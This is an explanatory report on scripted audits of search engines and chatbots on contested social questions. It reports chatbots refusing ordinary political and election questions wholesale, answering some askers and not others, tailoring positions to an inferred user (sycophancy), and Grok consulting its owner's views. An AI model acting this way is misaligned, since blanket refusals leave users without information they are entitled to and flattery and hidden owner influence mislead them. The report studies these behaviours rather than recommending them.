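# Auditing Chatbots Like Search Engines: Do Provider, Query or Location Shape Answers on Contested Social Questions?

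## Scripted audits, search engines and chatbots

Two people may get quite different answers when they ask an online service about the same contested social question, meaning one that divides the public over values or policy, such as abortion or immigration. They may have used services from different companies, worded the question differently, written in different languages or asked from different countries. In everyday use several of these factors tend to differ at once, so comparing the two answers does not show which factor caused the difference.

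Researchers who study search engines get round this by scripting the users, with software that sends chosen queries from chosen places and stores the results. *The Role of Search Engines* (Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues, 2025) used this method on LGBTIQ+ issues and found that the choice of search engine affected exposure to low-credibility, partisan pages more than the query, language or location did. It is less clear that the method can work as well for chatbots, because a search engine ranks pages written by other people, while a chatbot writes a new answer each time. The provider, meaning the company that runs the service and the choices it makes about it, also has more places to intervene.

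Chatbots differ in how they handle contested questions. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems on five topics, randomly assigning each scripted user a political identity. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position and shifted it towards the user's politics. Google's Gemma refused every user. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. These results suggest that the provider shapes the answer. But the language of the query can also matter within a single company's product. Timoneda cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's consumer chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and only 19% in English.

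### What a sock-puppet audit is

In a sock-puppet audit, software poses as a user, sends chosen inputs to a service and records the outputs. A sock puppet is internet slang for a false online identity. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes this design as one of five ways to look for discrimination on internet platforms.

Researchers adapted the sock-puppet audit from an older kind of field experiment. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing, and researchers later used them to test employers. In a common version, researchers send real employers two equivalent résumés, one under the name "Emily" and the other under "Lakisha", and count the replies. Because the qualifications are the same, a consistent gap in replies suggests that the name made the difference.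 A sock-puppet audit works the same way but uses programs instead of actors or letters.

The housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, so they didn't need to determine whether any particular landlord discriminated. Algorithm audits, by contrast, usually target a single platform. Sandvig and colleagues thought it silly to speak of auditing "all search engine providers" when Google's share reached 98% in some countries. They added that every platform has its own interface, so testers have to build separate software for each. Comparing providers therefore takes more work than auditing one.

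They also doubted that sock puppets would be workable in many important situations, because sending false users to a platform could break its terms of service and perhaps the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They preferred to pay real people to run the searches. Researchers used sock puppets anyway, though the design did not become the most common one. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 algorithm audits and counted 12 that used sock puppets, 30 that scraped pages directly and 16 that recruited a crowd.

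For this question, the main alternative to a scripted audit is to collect what real users see, for instance through a browser plug-in that records their searches and results. This captures real habits and account histories, but the researcher cannot control who asks what, when, or from where. If users of one search engine see worse pages than users of another, the cause may be the engine or differences in what the users type. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) describes collecting users' results as observation and a sock-puppet audit as an experiment, because in the audit the researcher changes the variable of interest and then measures what happens.

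Scripted bots give auditors control, but *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an audit of YouTube that recruited real users, objects that bots have simple, artificial histories unlike those of people. Auditors who see only outputs can also identify effects more easily than their causes inside the system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) finds this limit in nearly all outside audits, since few researchers get to read a platform's code.

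Sock puppets also differ from tests run through a developer interface (API), which programs use to send requests to a service. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, lists the two as separate kinds of audit. An API test bypasses the website or app and anything the provider has added there.

### How a search engine produces a page

Google describes three stages in its search engine: crawling, indexing and serving results. Programs called crawlers download pages, finding most of them through links on pages they already know. During indexing, the system analyses each page's text and tags, groups near-duplicates, picks one page to represent each group, and records signals such as the page's language and the country its content is local to. Google does not guarantee that it will index a given page. To serve results, the system finds pages in the index that match the query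 and ranks them by hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location, language and device. For example, a search for bicycle repair shops returns different results in Paris and Hong Kong.

The provider makes choices at all three stages, and people have worried most about its choices in ranking. Sandvig and colleagues describe SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960. Staff noticed that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and they chose display criteria that favoured American's own flights. The airline's president told Congress that the company had built the system to give its flights this advantage. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

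Users affect search results through their queries, settings and history. Google uses the display language and, where a browser passes them on, the browser's preferred languages to help decide which language to show results in. For people who are signed in, saved activity can reorder the results. Location matters mainly when results are served, through the vantage point, which is the network location the query appears to come from. According to Google's help page on why results differ, area, language and device still affect results when personalised recommendations are turned off.

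The same help page lists time as perhaps one of the biggest reasons people's search results differ. New pages enter the index constantly, and changes to the ranking reach some data centres before others, so two searches a few minutes apart can return different results. In *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021) therefore started all their scripted browsers at the same minute. They also ran several machines under identical conditions to measure how much the results varied because of factors they did not control.

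### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot produces answers with a language model instead of ranking a shared stock of finished ones. A language model is a program trained on very large collections of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Further training turns this predictor into an assistant. In the usual process Timoneda describes, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, has people rank several answers to the same prompt, and then adjusts the model towards the kind of answer they rank highly. Somebody has to tell those people what a good answer to a question about abortion is, and whether it should take a side. The provider therefore exerts much of its influence before anyone uses the chatbot.

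Chat apps add to the questions they receive. The most important addition is the system prompt, the provider's standing instructions to the model, which users usually cannot see. Anthropic publishes its own. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) instructs the model to be cautious about sharing personal opinions on contested political topics and allows it to give a fair overview of existing positions instead. Anthropic says it first trains the model to treat political viewpoints evenly, then uses the system prompt as a second layer, adding explicit instructions on neutrality to every conversation on its website, Claude.ai.

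Other providers have written different instructions. The Decoder reported in July 2025 that xAI's system prompt for Grok 4 told the model to seek sources representing all parties on contentious topics, and permitted "politically incorrect statements" if they were well supported. The prompt did not tell the model to consult the views of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, yet its reasoning on a question about US immigration policy showed it searching for Musk's views. xAI has since said that it stopped this behaviour, but the episode shows that a published system prompt may explain only part of how a product behaves.

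The app also passes along the earlier conversation and, on some services, saved memories about the user. The model can therefore receive much more from the user than a search box would collect, which makes a neutral user hard to script. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put standard political questionnaires to six models and varied only the asker's stated identity, collecting 30,990 responses. All six leaned left when the asker stated no identity. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that part of this lean comes from the models adapting to the sort of person who would send such a questionnaire. If they are right, leaving out a sock puppet's identity does not make it a neutral user.

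Next, the chatbot may search the web. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that the system typically rewrites the question into one or more queries, which it sends to outside search companies. Location can affect these queries because ChatGPT estimates the user's general location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and can turn "good restaurants near me" into "top restaurants San Francisco". Memory can change the query too, so a user who once mentioned being vegan may get a search for vegan restaurants. The IP address may have much less effect when the model answers from its training alone. When the chatbot does search, its answer depends partly on the index and ranking of the outside search company the provider chose.

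The model then writes the answer token by token. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software usually draws one at random in proportion to them. An early draw can change the rest of the answer, so sending the same prompt again can produce different wording, and sometimes a different position, even when the user and location are the same.

Finally, a service may moderate its answers by refusing a request or responding evasively because of its subject. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, studied three chatbots around the 2024 elections and distinguished two forms of moderation. A provider can retrain the model, or it can add a layer on top that blocks the answer and shows a stock message. Judging from the web page's code, they think Microsoft added such a layer to Copilot in May 2024. Timoneda points out, however, that an observer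 usually cannot tell whether a refusal came from training, the system prompt or a filter. This matters less when measuring the provider's influence, since the provider is responsible for all three.

### Separating the causes

A factor is anything that a tester varies on purpose, such as provider, language, wording or location. In an invented example, a tester asks two chatbots the same question in English and in German, and counts the arguments for restricting immigration in each answer.

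| | English | German | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chatbot B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

This is a crossed design because every chatbot receives the question in every language. If the tester had asked A only in English and B only in German, the scores would have been 0 and 3, and the tester could not have determined how much of the gap was due to the chatbot rather than the language.

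A factor's share of the variance is the fraction of the total variation in the scores that goes with that factor. The total is the sum of the scores' squared distances from the overall mean of 1.5, which is 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5. Replacing each score with its chatbot's mean gives 1, 1, 2 and 2. Each of these values is 0.5 from the overall mean, so the squared distances add up to 1, and the provider accounts for 1/5 of the variance, or 20%. Replacing each score with its language's mean gives four values that are each 1 from the overall mean. Their squared distances add up to 4, so language accounts for 80%.

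Provider and language account for all of the variance here, because German adds two arguments on both chatbots. Suppose instead that B scored 1 in both languages. Language would then matter on A but not on B, which statisticians call an interaction because the effect of one factor depends on another. Both chatbots would average 1, so the provider's own share would fall to zero, with language and the interaction each accounting for half of the variance. Yet the two chatbots would still give different answers in each language, so a small provider share can hide a real difference between companies. Timoneda's abortion results show the same kind of interaction, since the user's politics changed what some systems did but made no difference to Gemma, which refused everyone. Chatbot answers can also differ by chance between runs. With a single answer in each cell, such a difference looks exactly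 like an interaction, so the tester has to send every prompt repeatedly.

Testing every combination of factors takes some care, even with search engines. Ulloa and colleagues programmed each scripted browser to move to the next engine and the next query at the same time. With two engines and four queries, a single browser would send the first and third queries only to one engine and the second and fourth only to the other, missing half of the combinations. They preferred to solve this by adding a second machine that starts on the other engine, which covers the missing combinations and keeps the searches simultaneous.

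Location and language are the factors that studies most easily confound. Rönnback and colleagues always sent queries in the local language. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) gave its sock puppets American network addresses and time zones, with matching language settings. This helps them pass as American users, but it prevents the study from separating the effects of language and location. Stanusch and colleagues came closer to separating them by questioning Copilot in ten languages while keeping a Dutch IP address where possible. Copilot refused 93% of the prompts about the EU election in English and 23% in Greek. The user's country is unlikely to explain that gap, but the test cannot show what effect country has. Measuring that effect would require sending the same question in both German and English from both Berlin and London.

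## How controlled query audits of search engines are designed and checked

Most of the work in a scripted search audit goes into making sure that any difference between two result pages comes from the factor being tested rather than a leftover cookie, a news event between the searches, or chance.

### Writing the queries

Rönnback and colleagues employed a local specialist on LGBTIQ+ rights for each language and ended up with 3,766 queries. Each query has a polarity, either neutral or negative towards its subject. For example, "gay rights" is neutral and "gay agenda" is negative. In queries about named opponents of LGBTIQ+ rights, polarity refers to the person, so "Chaya Raichik is homophobic" is negative and "Chaya Raichik is right" is neutral. Negative queries about these opponents may well lead to pages that are friendly to LGBTIQ+ people, so the researchers analysed queries about people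 separately from queries about topics.

The specialists worked independently and rarely produced direct translations of each other's queries, because arguments and slurs differ from country to country. This makes the queries realistic, but a difference between German and British results may come from the query lists. The British list also has 306 negative queries and 198 neutral ones, while the French list is almost even, so an average over all British results gives more weight to hostile wording.

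Translating a single list avoids this problem. In *Algorithmically Curated Lies*, Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues studied the false story that the United States was funding laboratories in Ukraine to develop biological weapons. They translated one English query, "ukraine biolabs", into German, Ukrainian and Russian. This kept the question the same in all four languages, but they warn that their findings do not generalise beyond that one query. Translation can also shift a query's meaning. In *Googling in Russian Abroad*, Toepfl, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023) translated "COVID-19 truth" as "koronavirus pravda". *Pravda* means truth, but it is also part of the names of several newspapers, so the Russian query may have favoured those newspapers.

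### Sending the queries

Each scripted browser has to start with no stored data, so that the search engine cannot recognise it and adapt to its earlier searches. The program that Ulloa and colleagues wrote deletes cookies, history and other stored data before the first search and after every later one. It also clicks through the cookie-consent notices, which reappear every time because the deletion removes the record of the previous response.

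Auditors then choose where the browser's searches appear to come from. They can rent machines in a data centre in the right region or send the traffic through a proxy, an intermediary computer whose network address reaches the search engine in place of the researcher's. Rönnback and colleagues used residential proxies, which have the addresses of household connections, in four cities per country. They also used every available localisation setting. British searches went to Google's .co.uk site and German ones to its .de site, and on Bing and Mojeek, a small British search engine, they set the region and language. They used the same .com address for Yandex, the Russian search engine, in every country, so only the proxy and the query itself indicated the user's country.

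To keep their machines synchronized, Ulloa and colleagues started a new round of searches every seven minutes and kept each search routine under about four minutes, which left time for a slow page to reload. They rotated browsers through the engines so that no engine would receive all its queries from one set of addresses and a broken machine would not reduce the data for only one engine.

Rönnback and colleagues ran their full set of queries three times between April and June 2024. From each page they kept the first ten organic results, which are the ordinary ranked links. They left out news boxes, videos and side panels because these differ too much between engines to compare directly.

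Some searches fail, and the failure rate can differ between search engines and between browsers. Ulloa and colleagues measured coverage, the proportion of browsers that got at least one page of results. Across 15 data collections on up to eight engines, coverage was usually above 80%. In October 2020, however, Yandex identified most of the browsers as bots and required them to solve CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to block programs. Only 5% of the Chrome browsers and 1% of the Firefox browsers got results. In the same collection, Google returned results to 99% of the Firefox browsers and 30% of the Chrome browsers. Search engines may also alter a query automatically. One changed the Spanish "protesta" (protest) to "protestant". Auditors therefore have to check what the engine searched for as well as what their program typed.

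### Measuring how far two result pages overlap

The simplest measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of results two lists share by the number of distinct results across both. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. Suppose one engine returns pages A, B, C, D and E in that order, and another returns B, A, C, F and G. They share three of seven distinct pages, so the index is 3/7, or about 0.43.

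The Jaccard index ignores order, although people pay most attention to the top of the page. Rank-biased overlap takes order into account by comparing the lists at every depth: the first result alone, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. At each depth *d* it takes the share of results that the lists have in common and multiplies it by a weight that shrinks further down:

RBO = (1 − *p*) × the sum over all depths *d* of *p*^(*d*−1) × (shared results in the first *d*) / *d*

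The researcher chooses *p*, a number between 0 and 1, and a lower value puts more weight on the top results. *Digital Gatekeeping* (Damião, Reis and colleagues, 2025), an audit of search results on the Israel-Palestine conflict, uses 0.7. With that value, the two invented lists compare as follows.

| Depth | First list so far | Second list so far | Share in common | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
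| 1 | A | B | 0 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | B, A | 1 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 3 | A, B, C | B, A, C | 1 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | B, A, C, F | 0.75 | 0.103 | 0.077 |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | B, A, C, F, G | 0.6 | 0.072 | 0.043 |

The products add up to 0.48. The weights add up to 0.83 because the remaining weight belongs to results below the fifth. Dividing 0.48 by 0.83 puts the score back on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives 0.57. If the second engine had returned A, B, F, G and C instead, the Jaccard index would still be 0.43, but this rescaled overlap would rise to 0.84 because the top two results would match exactly.

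### Measuring the engine's own randomness

In *The Matter of Chance*, Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa (2021) set up 200 scripted browsers in Frankfurt in February 2020 and assigned 32 or 33 to each of six search engines. The browsers ran at the same minute, with the same settings and neighbouring network addresses, and searched for "us elections" and the names of three candidates. Browsers using the same engine still received different results.

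Auditors use this noise as a baseline. Suppose two identical browsers in Berlin share 80% of their results on average, while a browser in Berlin and one in London share 70%. Location then accounts for a drop of ten percentage points. With only one browser in each city, auditors would find that 30% of the results differed and might attribute the whole difference to location.

An influential 2013 study of Google by Hannák and colleagues used a single control browser to measure noise. Urman and colleagues doubt that one is enough, because noise may not affect every identical search equally. With more browsers, the auditor can compare every possible pair, and 200 browsers make 19,900 pairs. These pairs are not independent, because each browser appears in 199 of them. A statistical test that treats them as independent will make a result look more certain than it is.

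The baseline must also come from the same engine and query as the effect being measured. For *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19*, Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2020) had 200 browsers search for "coronavirus" in English, Russian and Chinese on the same day as the election searches. On Google and Bing, identical browsers mostly got the same top ten results but differed further down. On DuckDuckGo and Yandex, the top ten varied as well. Results for "coronavirus", then a new and fast-moving subject, varied more than results for "US elections". An auditor who applied Google's baseline to DuckDuckGo would mistake some of DuckDuckGo's normal variation for an effect of location or language.

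### Judging what the pages contain

Overlap shows whether two pages of results differ, but not whether one is less reliable or more partisan. To find that out, auditors either look up a rating for each website or have people read the pages.

Rönnback and colleagues used ratings from NewsGuard, a company that has assessed about 12,000 web domains. NewsGuard scores each domain's credibility from 0 to 100 using a weighted sum of nine criteria, such as whether it often publishes deceptive headlines. It considers domains that score below 60 untrustworthy. It also labels domains as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither, and flags those that have published disinformation. Every page takes the rating of its site. This is reasonable for a newspaper but not for YouTube or Facebook, so the researchers left such platforms out. On other sites, an accurate article from a publisher with a poor record still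 counts as low-credibility.

The great advantage of using NewsGuard's site ratings is scale, since no team could read the 561,317 results in the analysis. But NewsGuard rated sites in only three of the languages searched, so the study had to exclude the results from five of its eight countries. In the remaining three, NewsGuard had rated the sites behind 50.5% of the results from Bing, 44.8% from Yandex, 34.9% from Google and 21.4% from Mojeek. The study's percentages are shares of these rated results, so they count only about two of the ten links on an average Mojeek page.

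Rönnback and colleagues argue that their audit underestimates the problem, because the missing sites are mostly obscure and obscure sites are more likely to be polarising. That may be true of the total, but it is less clear how the missing sites affect the comparison between engines, because Mojeek's unrated links could be fringe news sites or the pages of small charities and clinics.

Hand-coding covers every page but takes longer. It is feasible for smaller audits because the same pages keep coming up. Kuznetsova and colleagues collected 15,957 results that led to only 381 different pages. Two coders judged the pages using written definitions. Their agreement score on misinformation was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

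Agreement between coders does not show that their definitions are good. The biolabs coders sorted pages by whether they promoted the false story, debunked it or mentioned it without taking a clear position. The researchers then counted every page that mentioned the story without explicitly debunking it as containing misinformation. On Bing in German, 30.1% of results only mentioned the story, so this choice makes a large difference to the total.

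Political leaning is even harder to code. Damião and colleagues asked ChatGPT and paid online workers whether news articles favoured Israel or Palestine, and ChatGPT classed far more of them as neutral than the workers did.

### What earlier audits found about engines and language

Several audits before the LGBTIQ+ study found large differences between engines. In the COVID-19 audit, most pairs of engines shared less than 25% of their results. The exception was DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, which shared almost 50%. Both rely partly on Bing's results, so an audit of all three covers fewer than three independent providers. Rönnback and colleagues avoided this by choosing four engines that work independently of one another.

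The COVID-19 team also classified the 20 most frequent English results on each engine by type of source, because low overlap alone does not mean that one engine's results are worse. Health organisations supplied almost half of these results on Bing and less than a quarter on Google, where government sites were more common.

Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues (2021), in *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job*, looked directly for misleading content. They sent six queries, including "flat earth", "illuminati" and "george soros", to five search engines from Ohio, California and London in March and May 2021, then hand-coded the 375 pages returned. Google returned almost nothing that promoted a conspiracy theory. Yandex returned the most, with Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo in between. Results also depended heavily on the query. For "flat earth" and "illuminati", between a quarter and a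 half of the results on Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo promoted the theory, while "qanon" brought up mostly debunking. Location made little difference, but all three places were English-speaking and the team searched only in English.

The biolabs audit added language as a variable. Kuznetsova and colleagues sent their query in four languages from Paris, Frankfurt and Zurich to three search engines, in four rounds over two days in June 2022. By their broad definition, 33% of the results on Google contained false content, compared with 44% on Bing and 70% on Yandex. Google's lead depended on the language of the query. On Google, 10.0% of the German results and 19.9% of the English ones promoted the story, compared with 63.8% of the Russian ones.

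They then used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed, to compare the odds that a result promotes the story instead of debunking it. The odds were about three times as high in Russian as in English, and 64% lower in Ukrainian than in English. The odds were 42% lower on Google than on Bing. The paper reports odds only 3% higher on Yandex than on Bing, which is hard to reconcile with the raw percentages and may be an error for three times as high. On either reading, changing the language affected the odds more than changing the engine. Changing the country had a much smaller effect, with odds 11% higher from Germany than from Switzerland and no detectable difference between France and Switzerland.

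Toepfl and colleagues separated the effect of query language from that of country, using only Google. In November 2020 they sent four queries about COVID-19 in both Russian and English from Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Germany and the United States, and collected 8,800 results. Results for the Russian queries were much the same in every country except Ukraine, where they included fewer conspiracy theories and fewer sites linked to Russia's ruling elite, probably because Ukraine's government had restricted Russian media. Language made a much larger difference than country, with sites linked to the Russian elite supplying 33.1% of the results for Russian queries and 3.8% for English ones.

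The size of that effect depended on what the coders counted. Language made almost no difference to the share of results containing a conspiracy theory that the page did not debunk, which was 6.9% in Russian and 6.6% in English. But 35.5% of the conspiracy pages in Russian blamed American plotters, against 5.8% in English. The team tested only Google, so their figures cannot show whether language affects results more than the choice of provider does.

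### What earlier audits found about location, history and wording

Damião and colleagues found more tailoring by location than most earlier work had. They used bots in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York to audit Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo with 27 queries about the Israel-Palestine conflict and 27 everyday ones, such as "how to tie a tie". Their noise baseline was the difference between results for bots in the same place. Results for bots in different places differed by more than this, and the gap was wider for queries about the conflict. An earlier audit within the United States had found that location mattered for local businesses but hardly at all for general terms. The results for the conflict queries suggest that search engines can treat a political subject more like a local one when it concerns particular territories.

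They then added features to the bots one at a time. The second group also had the browser set to each country's main language, and the differences grew, especially on Google. The third group had first visited 20 news pages, either about the conflict or about subjects such as films and recipes, and kept the cookies. The differences grew again, though the increase over the other groups was statistically significant only on Google. Google says it personalises results for signed-in users, but none of the bots had an account.

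This step-by-step design shows that results differ more as profiles become more distinct, but it does not test every combination of factors. No bot used Hebrew in Brazil or Portuguese in Israel, so the separate effect of browser language remains uncertain. The test of browsing history used only the ten conflict queries on which location and language had mattered least. Damião and colleagues therefore think they have probably underestimated the effect of browsing history.

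Other recent audits point to the wording of the query. *Search Engines in Polarized Media Environment* (Makhortykh, 2025) audited Google and Bing before the 2024 US election, collecting about 305,000 results according to *Patterns in Search Results for Queries about the 2024 US Election* (Bruns, 2026). Republican queries brought up more right-leaning sources, while Democratic and neutral queries brought up more left-leaning ones. The query mattered more than the engine, except in Google's news block, where right-leaning sources were less visible. But most queries were politicians' names, so the difference partly reflects whom people searched for, and Google and Bing are fairly similar engines. They also behaved alike in the LGBTIQ+ study, where the large gap was between them and the other two engines.

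In January 2024, another audit by Makhortykh compared neutral queries with versions that echoed Russian propaganda on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. According to Bruns's account of the talk, *Search Results Supporting Russian Propaganda on Russian and Western Search Engines* (2026), the slanted queries returned somewhat more results that supported the propaganda, especially on Yandex and Google. The user's region made no difference, and the language mattered only when it was Russian.

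### What scripting gives up

Scripted users lack accounts and real histories, and they send queries that researchers wrote. Few people may ever type "surgically mutilate trans confused kids", which is on the English list of the LGBTIQ+ study. The bots also behave mechanically, and Ulloa and colleagues admit that nobody outside the companies knows whether details such as how long the mouse rests on a link affect the results. An engine that recognises a bot may treat it differently from a person without blocking it.

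Researchers who use the method reply that collecting real users' results would not answer their question. Rönnback and colleagues needed to control the queries to compare neutral wording with negative, and very few real users search on an engine as small as Mojeek. Mojeek also does not personalise results, so a fair comparison with Google required switching off Google's personalisation. Rönnback and colleagues add that several studies found only small differences between personalised and generic results. Damião and colleagues argue that asking volunteers to hand over their search histories, or to search for sensitive material, intrudes on their privacy and could affect what they are shown later. On the risk of detection, they report that their bots met few CAPTCHAs. They expect real people, who have much longer histories, to see more tailoring than the bots did.

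These replies are convincing for studies that test whether engines treat the same anonymous user differently, but weaker for studies that rank the factors. An audit that gives every user a blank history cannot detect the effect of search history, however large that effect is in ordinary use. If choice of provider ranks first in such an audit, it does so only among the factors that the researchers varied. The evidence that personalisation is small is also mixed. In their review of earlier work, Urman and colleagues cite two studies of real users' results that found no political filter bubbles on Google, and a third that found significant personalisation around the 2016 US election.

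Restricting the analysis to organic results may hide some of the provider's influence. In the audit of the 2024 election, the engine had more influence than the query only in Google's news block, which a comparison of ranked links leaves out.

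## The case that the provider matters most

The strongest evidence for the provider's influence comes from search engines. Rönnback and colleagues audited results for LGBTIQ+ queries and found that the choice of engine mattered more than wording, language or location. Their analysis covers 1,297 queries in the UK, Germany and France, and 561,317 of the 1.5 million results the team collected in 2024. Researchers who test chatbots also find large gaps between companies, but they often find gaps of similar size between languages or countries, and a company that comes first in one study can come last in another.

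### What the search audit found

Of the four engines, Google and Bing form one pair and Mojeek and Yandex the other. The table shows how many results in every ten came from sites below NewsGuard's credibility threshold, and what share came from sites NewsGuard has flagged for disinformation. The last two columns cover only queries about topics, not people.

| Engine | Low-credibility results per ten | Disinformation-linked sites, neutral queries | Disinformation-linked sites, negative queries |
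|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | 0.1 | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |
| Google | 0.3 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Yandex | 1.9 | 2% | 14% |
| Mojeek | 2.9 | 3% | 9% |

The engines split the same way on political leaning. Most rated results on Google and Bing came from sites with no political leaning, and the rest leaned left more often than right. On Mojeek and Yandex, queries about topics returned nearly twice as many right-leaning sites as left-leaning ones. Low-credibility sites supplied 72% of the right-leaning results on Mojeek and 63% on Yandex, compared with roughly 16% on Google and Bing.

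To find the queries that led to the most polarising pages, Rönnback and colleagues combined leaning and credibility in a polarization score:

P(*q*) = *p* × (1 − *c* / 100)

Here *p* is the average political leaning of the results for query *q*, from −1 if every site leans left to 1 if every site leans right. Their average credibility score, *c*, runs from 0 to 100. If the results average 0.5 on leaning and 40 on credibility, the score is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The highest score in the study was 0.65, for "surgically mutilate trans confused kids" on Mojeek, and "lgbt lobby" reached 0.42 on Yandex. No query on Google scored above zero. Even the single word "transgender" scored 0.13 on Mojeek and −0.05 on Google.

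The score can miss polarising pages because it averages the results before multiplying. If half of a query's results came from unreliable left-wing sites and half from unreliable right-wing ones, the leanings would cancel out and the score would be zero. The plain counts in the table are therefore safer for comparing engines.

Nobody outside the companies can be sure why the engines differ. Mojeek deliberately promotes lesser-known sites, while critics have repeatedly accused Yandex of Kremlin influence. Rönnback and colleagues suggest a commercial explanation that would fit both. Google and Bing are already very good at finding relevant pages from reliable sources, so the easiest way for competitors to offer something different may be to serve people who distrust mainstream media.

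### How well the search finding holds up

The figures per ten cover only sites that NewsGuard had scored, which leaves out most of what Mojeek's users see. Rönnback and colleagues published the underlying counts, so readers can redo the calculation over all results.

| Engine | All results | Scored results | Low-credibility results | Per ten scored results | Per ten of all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
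| Bing | 152,988 | 73,481 | 862 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Google | 135,507 | 43,448 | 1,121 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Yandex | 135,460 | 46,920 | 8,933 | 1.90 | 0.66 |
| Mojeek | 137,362 | 28,413 | 8,184 | 2.88 | 0.60 |

Mojeek's figure falls from 2.9 to 0.6, and Yandex moves slightly ahead of it at 0.7. Known low-credibility sites therefore make up six or seven of every hundred links on both engines, far fewer than in the original figures. But Mojeek and Yandex still return between seven and twelve times as many of these sites as Google and Bing.

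The recalculated figures count every unscored site as reliable, which is surely too generous. Still, for the gap to close, about 8% of Google's unscored pages would have to come from low-credibility sites, even if none of Mojeek's did. That is three times the rate among Google's scored pages.

American conservatives also dispute NewsGuard's ratings, accusing the company of marking down right-leaning sites. NewsGuard replies that it applies the same non-political criteria to every site. Rönnback and colleagues acknowledge that right-leaning sites tend to score lower across NewsGuard's database. They defend the database as one of the most extensive and detailed sources available, but that doesn't answer the charge of bias.

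A better test is to exclude every right-leaning site from the published counts. Low-credibility sites then make up 6.0% of the remaining scored results on Mojeek and 6.9% on Yandex, compared with 1.0% on Google and 0.4% on Bing. Unfair ratings of right-leaning sites could therefore have exaggerated the gap, but they could not have created it.

The comparison between countries is much weaker than the comparison between engines. Within each country, all four engines received the same queries, so the choice of queries cannot explain why Mojeek's results differ from Google's. But each country had its own queries in its own language, and about two-thirds of the British topic queries were negative (201 of 294), compared with half of the German ones (141 of 278) and slightly under half of the French ones (66 of 142). The small gaps between countries therefore don't show how much the results would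 change if someone sent the same query in another language or from another place.

Rönnback and colleagues compared averages and did not fit a model that divides the variance among the factors. The eight percentages for disinformation-linked sites allow a rough estimate of each factor's share. If Bing's two figures count as zero, the engine accounts for the largest share of the variance, about half, while wording accounts for about a quarter and the interaction between them for the remaining quarter. This calculation ignores differences between individual queries, and a different set of engines would give different shares.

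The interaction arises because the engines respond differently to negative queries. They differ by at most about three percentage points on neutral queries, but by up to 14 on negative ones. Google and Bing mostly keep disinformation-linked sites off the first page whatever the user types, while Yandex returns them mainly for negative queries. Switching from neutral to negative queries on Yandex therefore changes the results more (12 points) than switching from Google to Yandex with neutral queries (2 points).

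Rönnback and colleagues describe the effect of wording as minor even on Mojeek and Yandex, with a rise from about 13 to 16 polarising results per hundred. This figure counts pages that are both partisan and low in credibility, so it measures something different from the disinformation flags. It may also pool queries about topics with queries about people. Neutral queries about opponents of LGBTIQ+ rights brought up slightly more problematic sites than negative ones did, so pooling would shrink the average effect.

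### Whether a chatbot answers at all

Chatbots can refuse to answer a question, whereas search engines nearly always return something. Stanusch and colleagues, who work with the European research group AI Forensics, asked three chatbots about the 2024 European and US elections and found that refusal rates differed greatly between companies. Google's Gemini answered only 2% of the prompts, while OpenAI's ChatGPT blocked very few.

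Microsoft's Copilot fell somewhere between the two, depending on the language. It blocked 96% of prompts about the US election in English and 20% in German, and the range across languages was nearly as wide for the EU election. The gap between languages on Copilot was almost as large as the gap between companies.

The two comparisons come from separate tests. The researchers typed 20 prompts in each of five languages into Gemini and ChatGPT by hand, but used software to send Copilot 100 prompts in each of ten languages, twice. Because the tests differed, the share of variance due to each factor can't be fairly calculated. Still, different prompts are unlikely to explain why one chatbot refused to answer nearly all of them and another refused almost none.

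Refusing was not clearly worse than answering, since ChatGPT got some of its answers wrong. For example, it said that no EU member state makes voting in European elections compulsory, although Belgium does.

Gemini was still avoiding politics that November. FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Just Asking Questions*, put questions about nine conspiracy theories to seven chatbots, counting two modes of Grok separately. Gemini gave a stock answer to 36 of the questions, saying that it couldn't help and suggesting a Google search. None of the other chatbots avoided answering often.

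By the following summer, refusals to answer questions about the news were rare. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) counted 17 among 3,113 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. This shows that a gap between providers can be huge on one set of questions and tiny on another. It does not prove that the companies had changed their policies on elections, because the questions were broader than the earlier ones about elections.

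### Accuracy and sources

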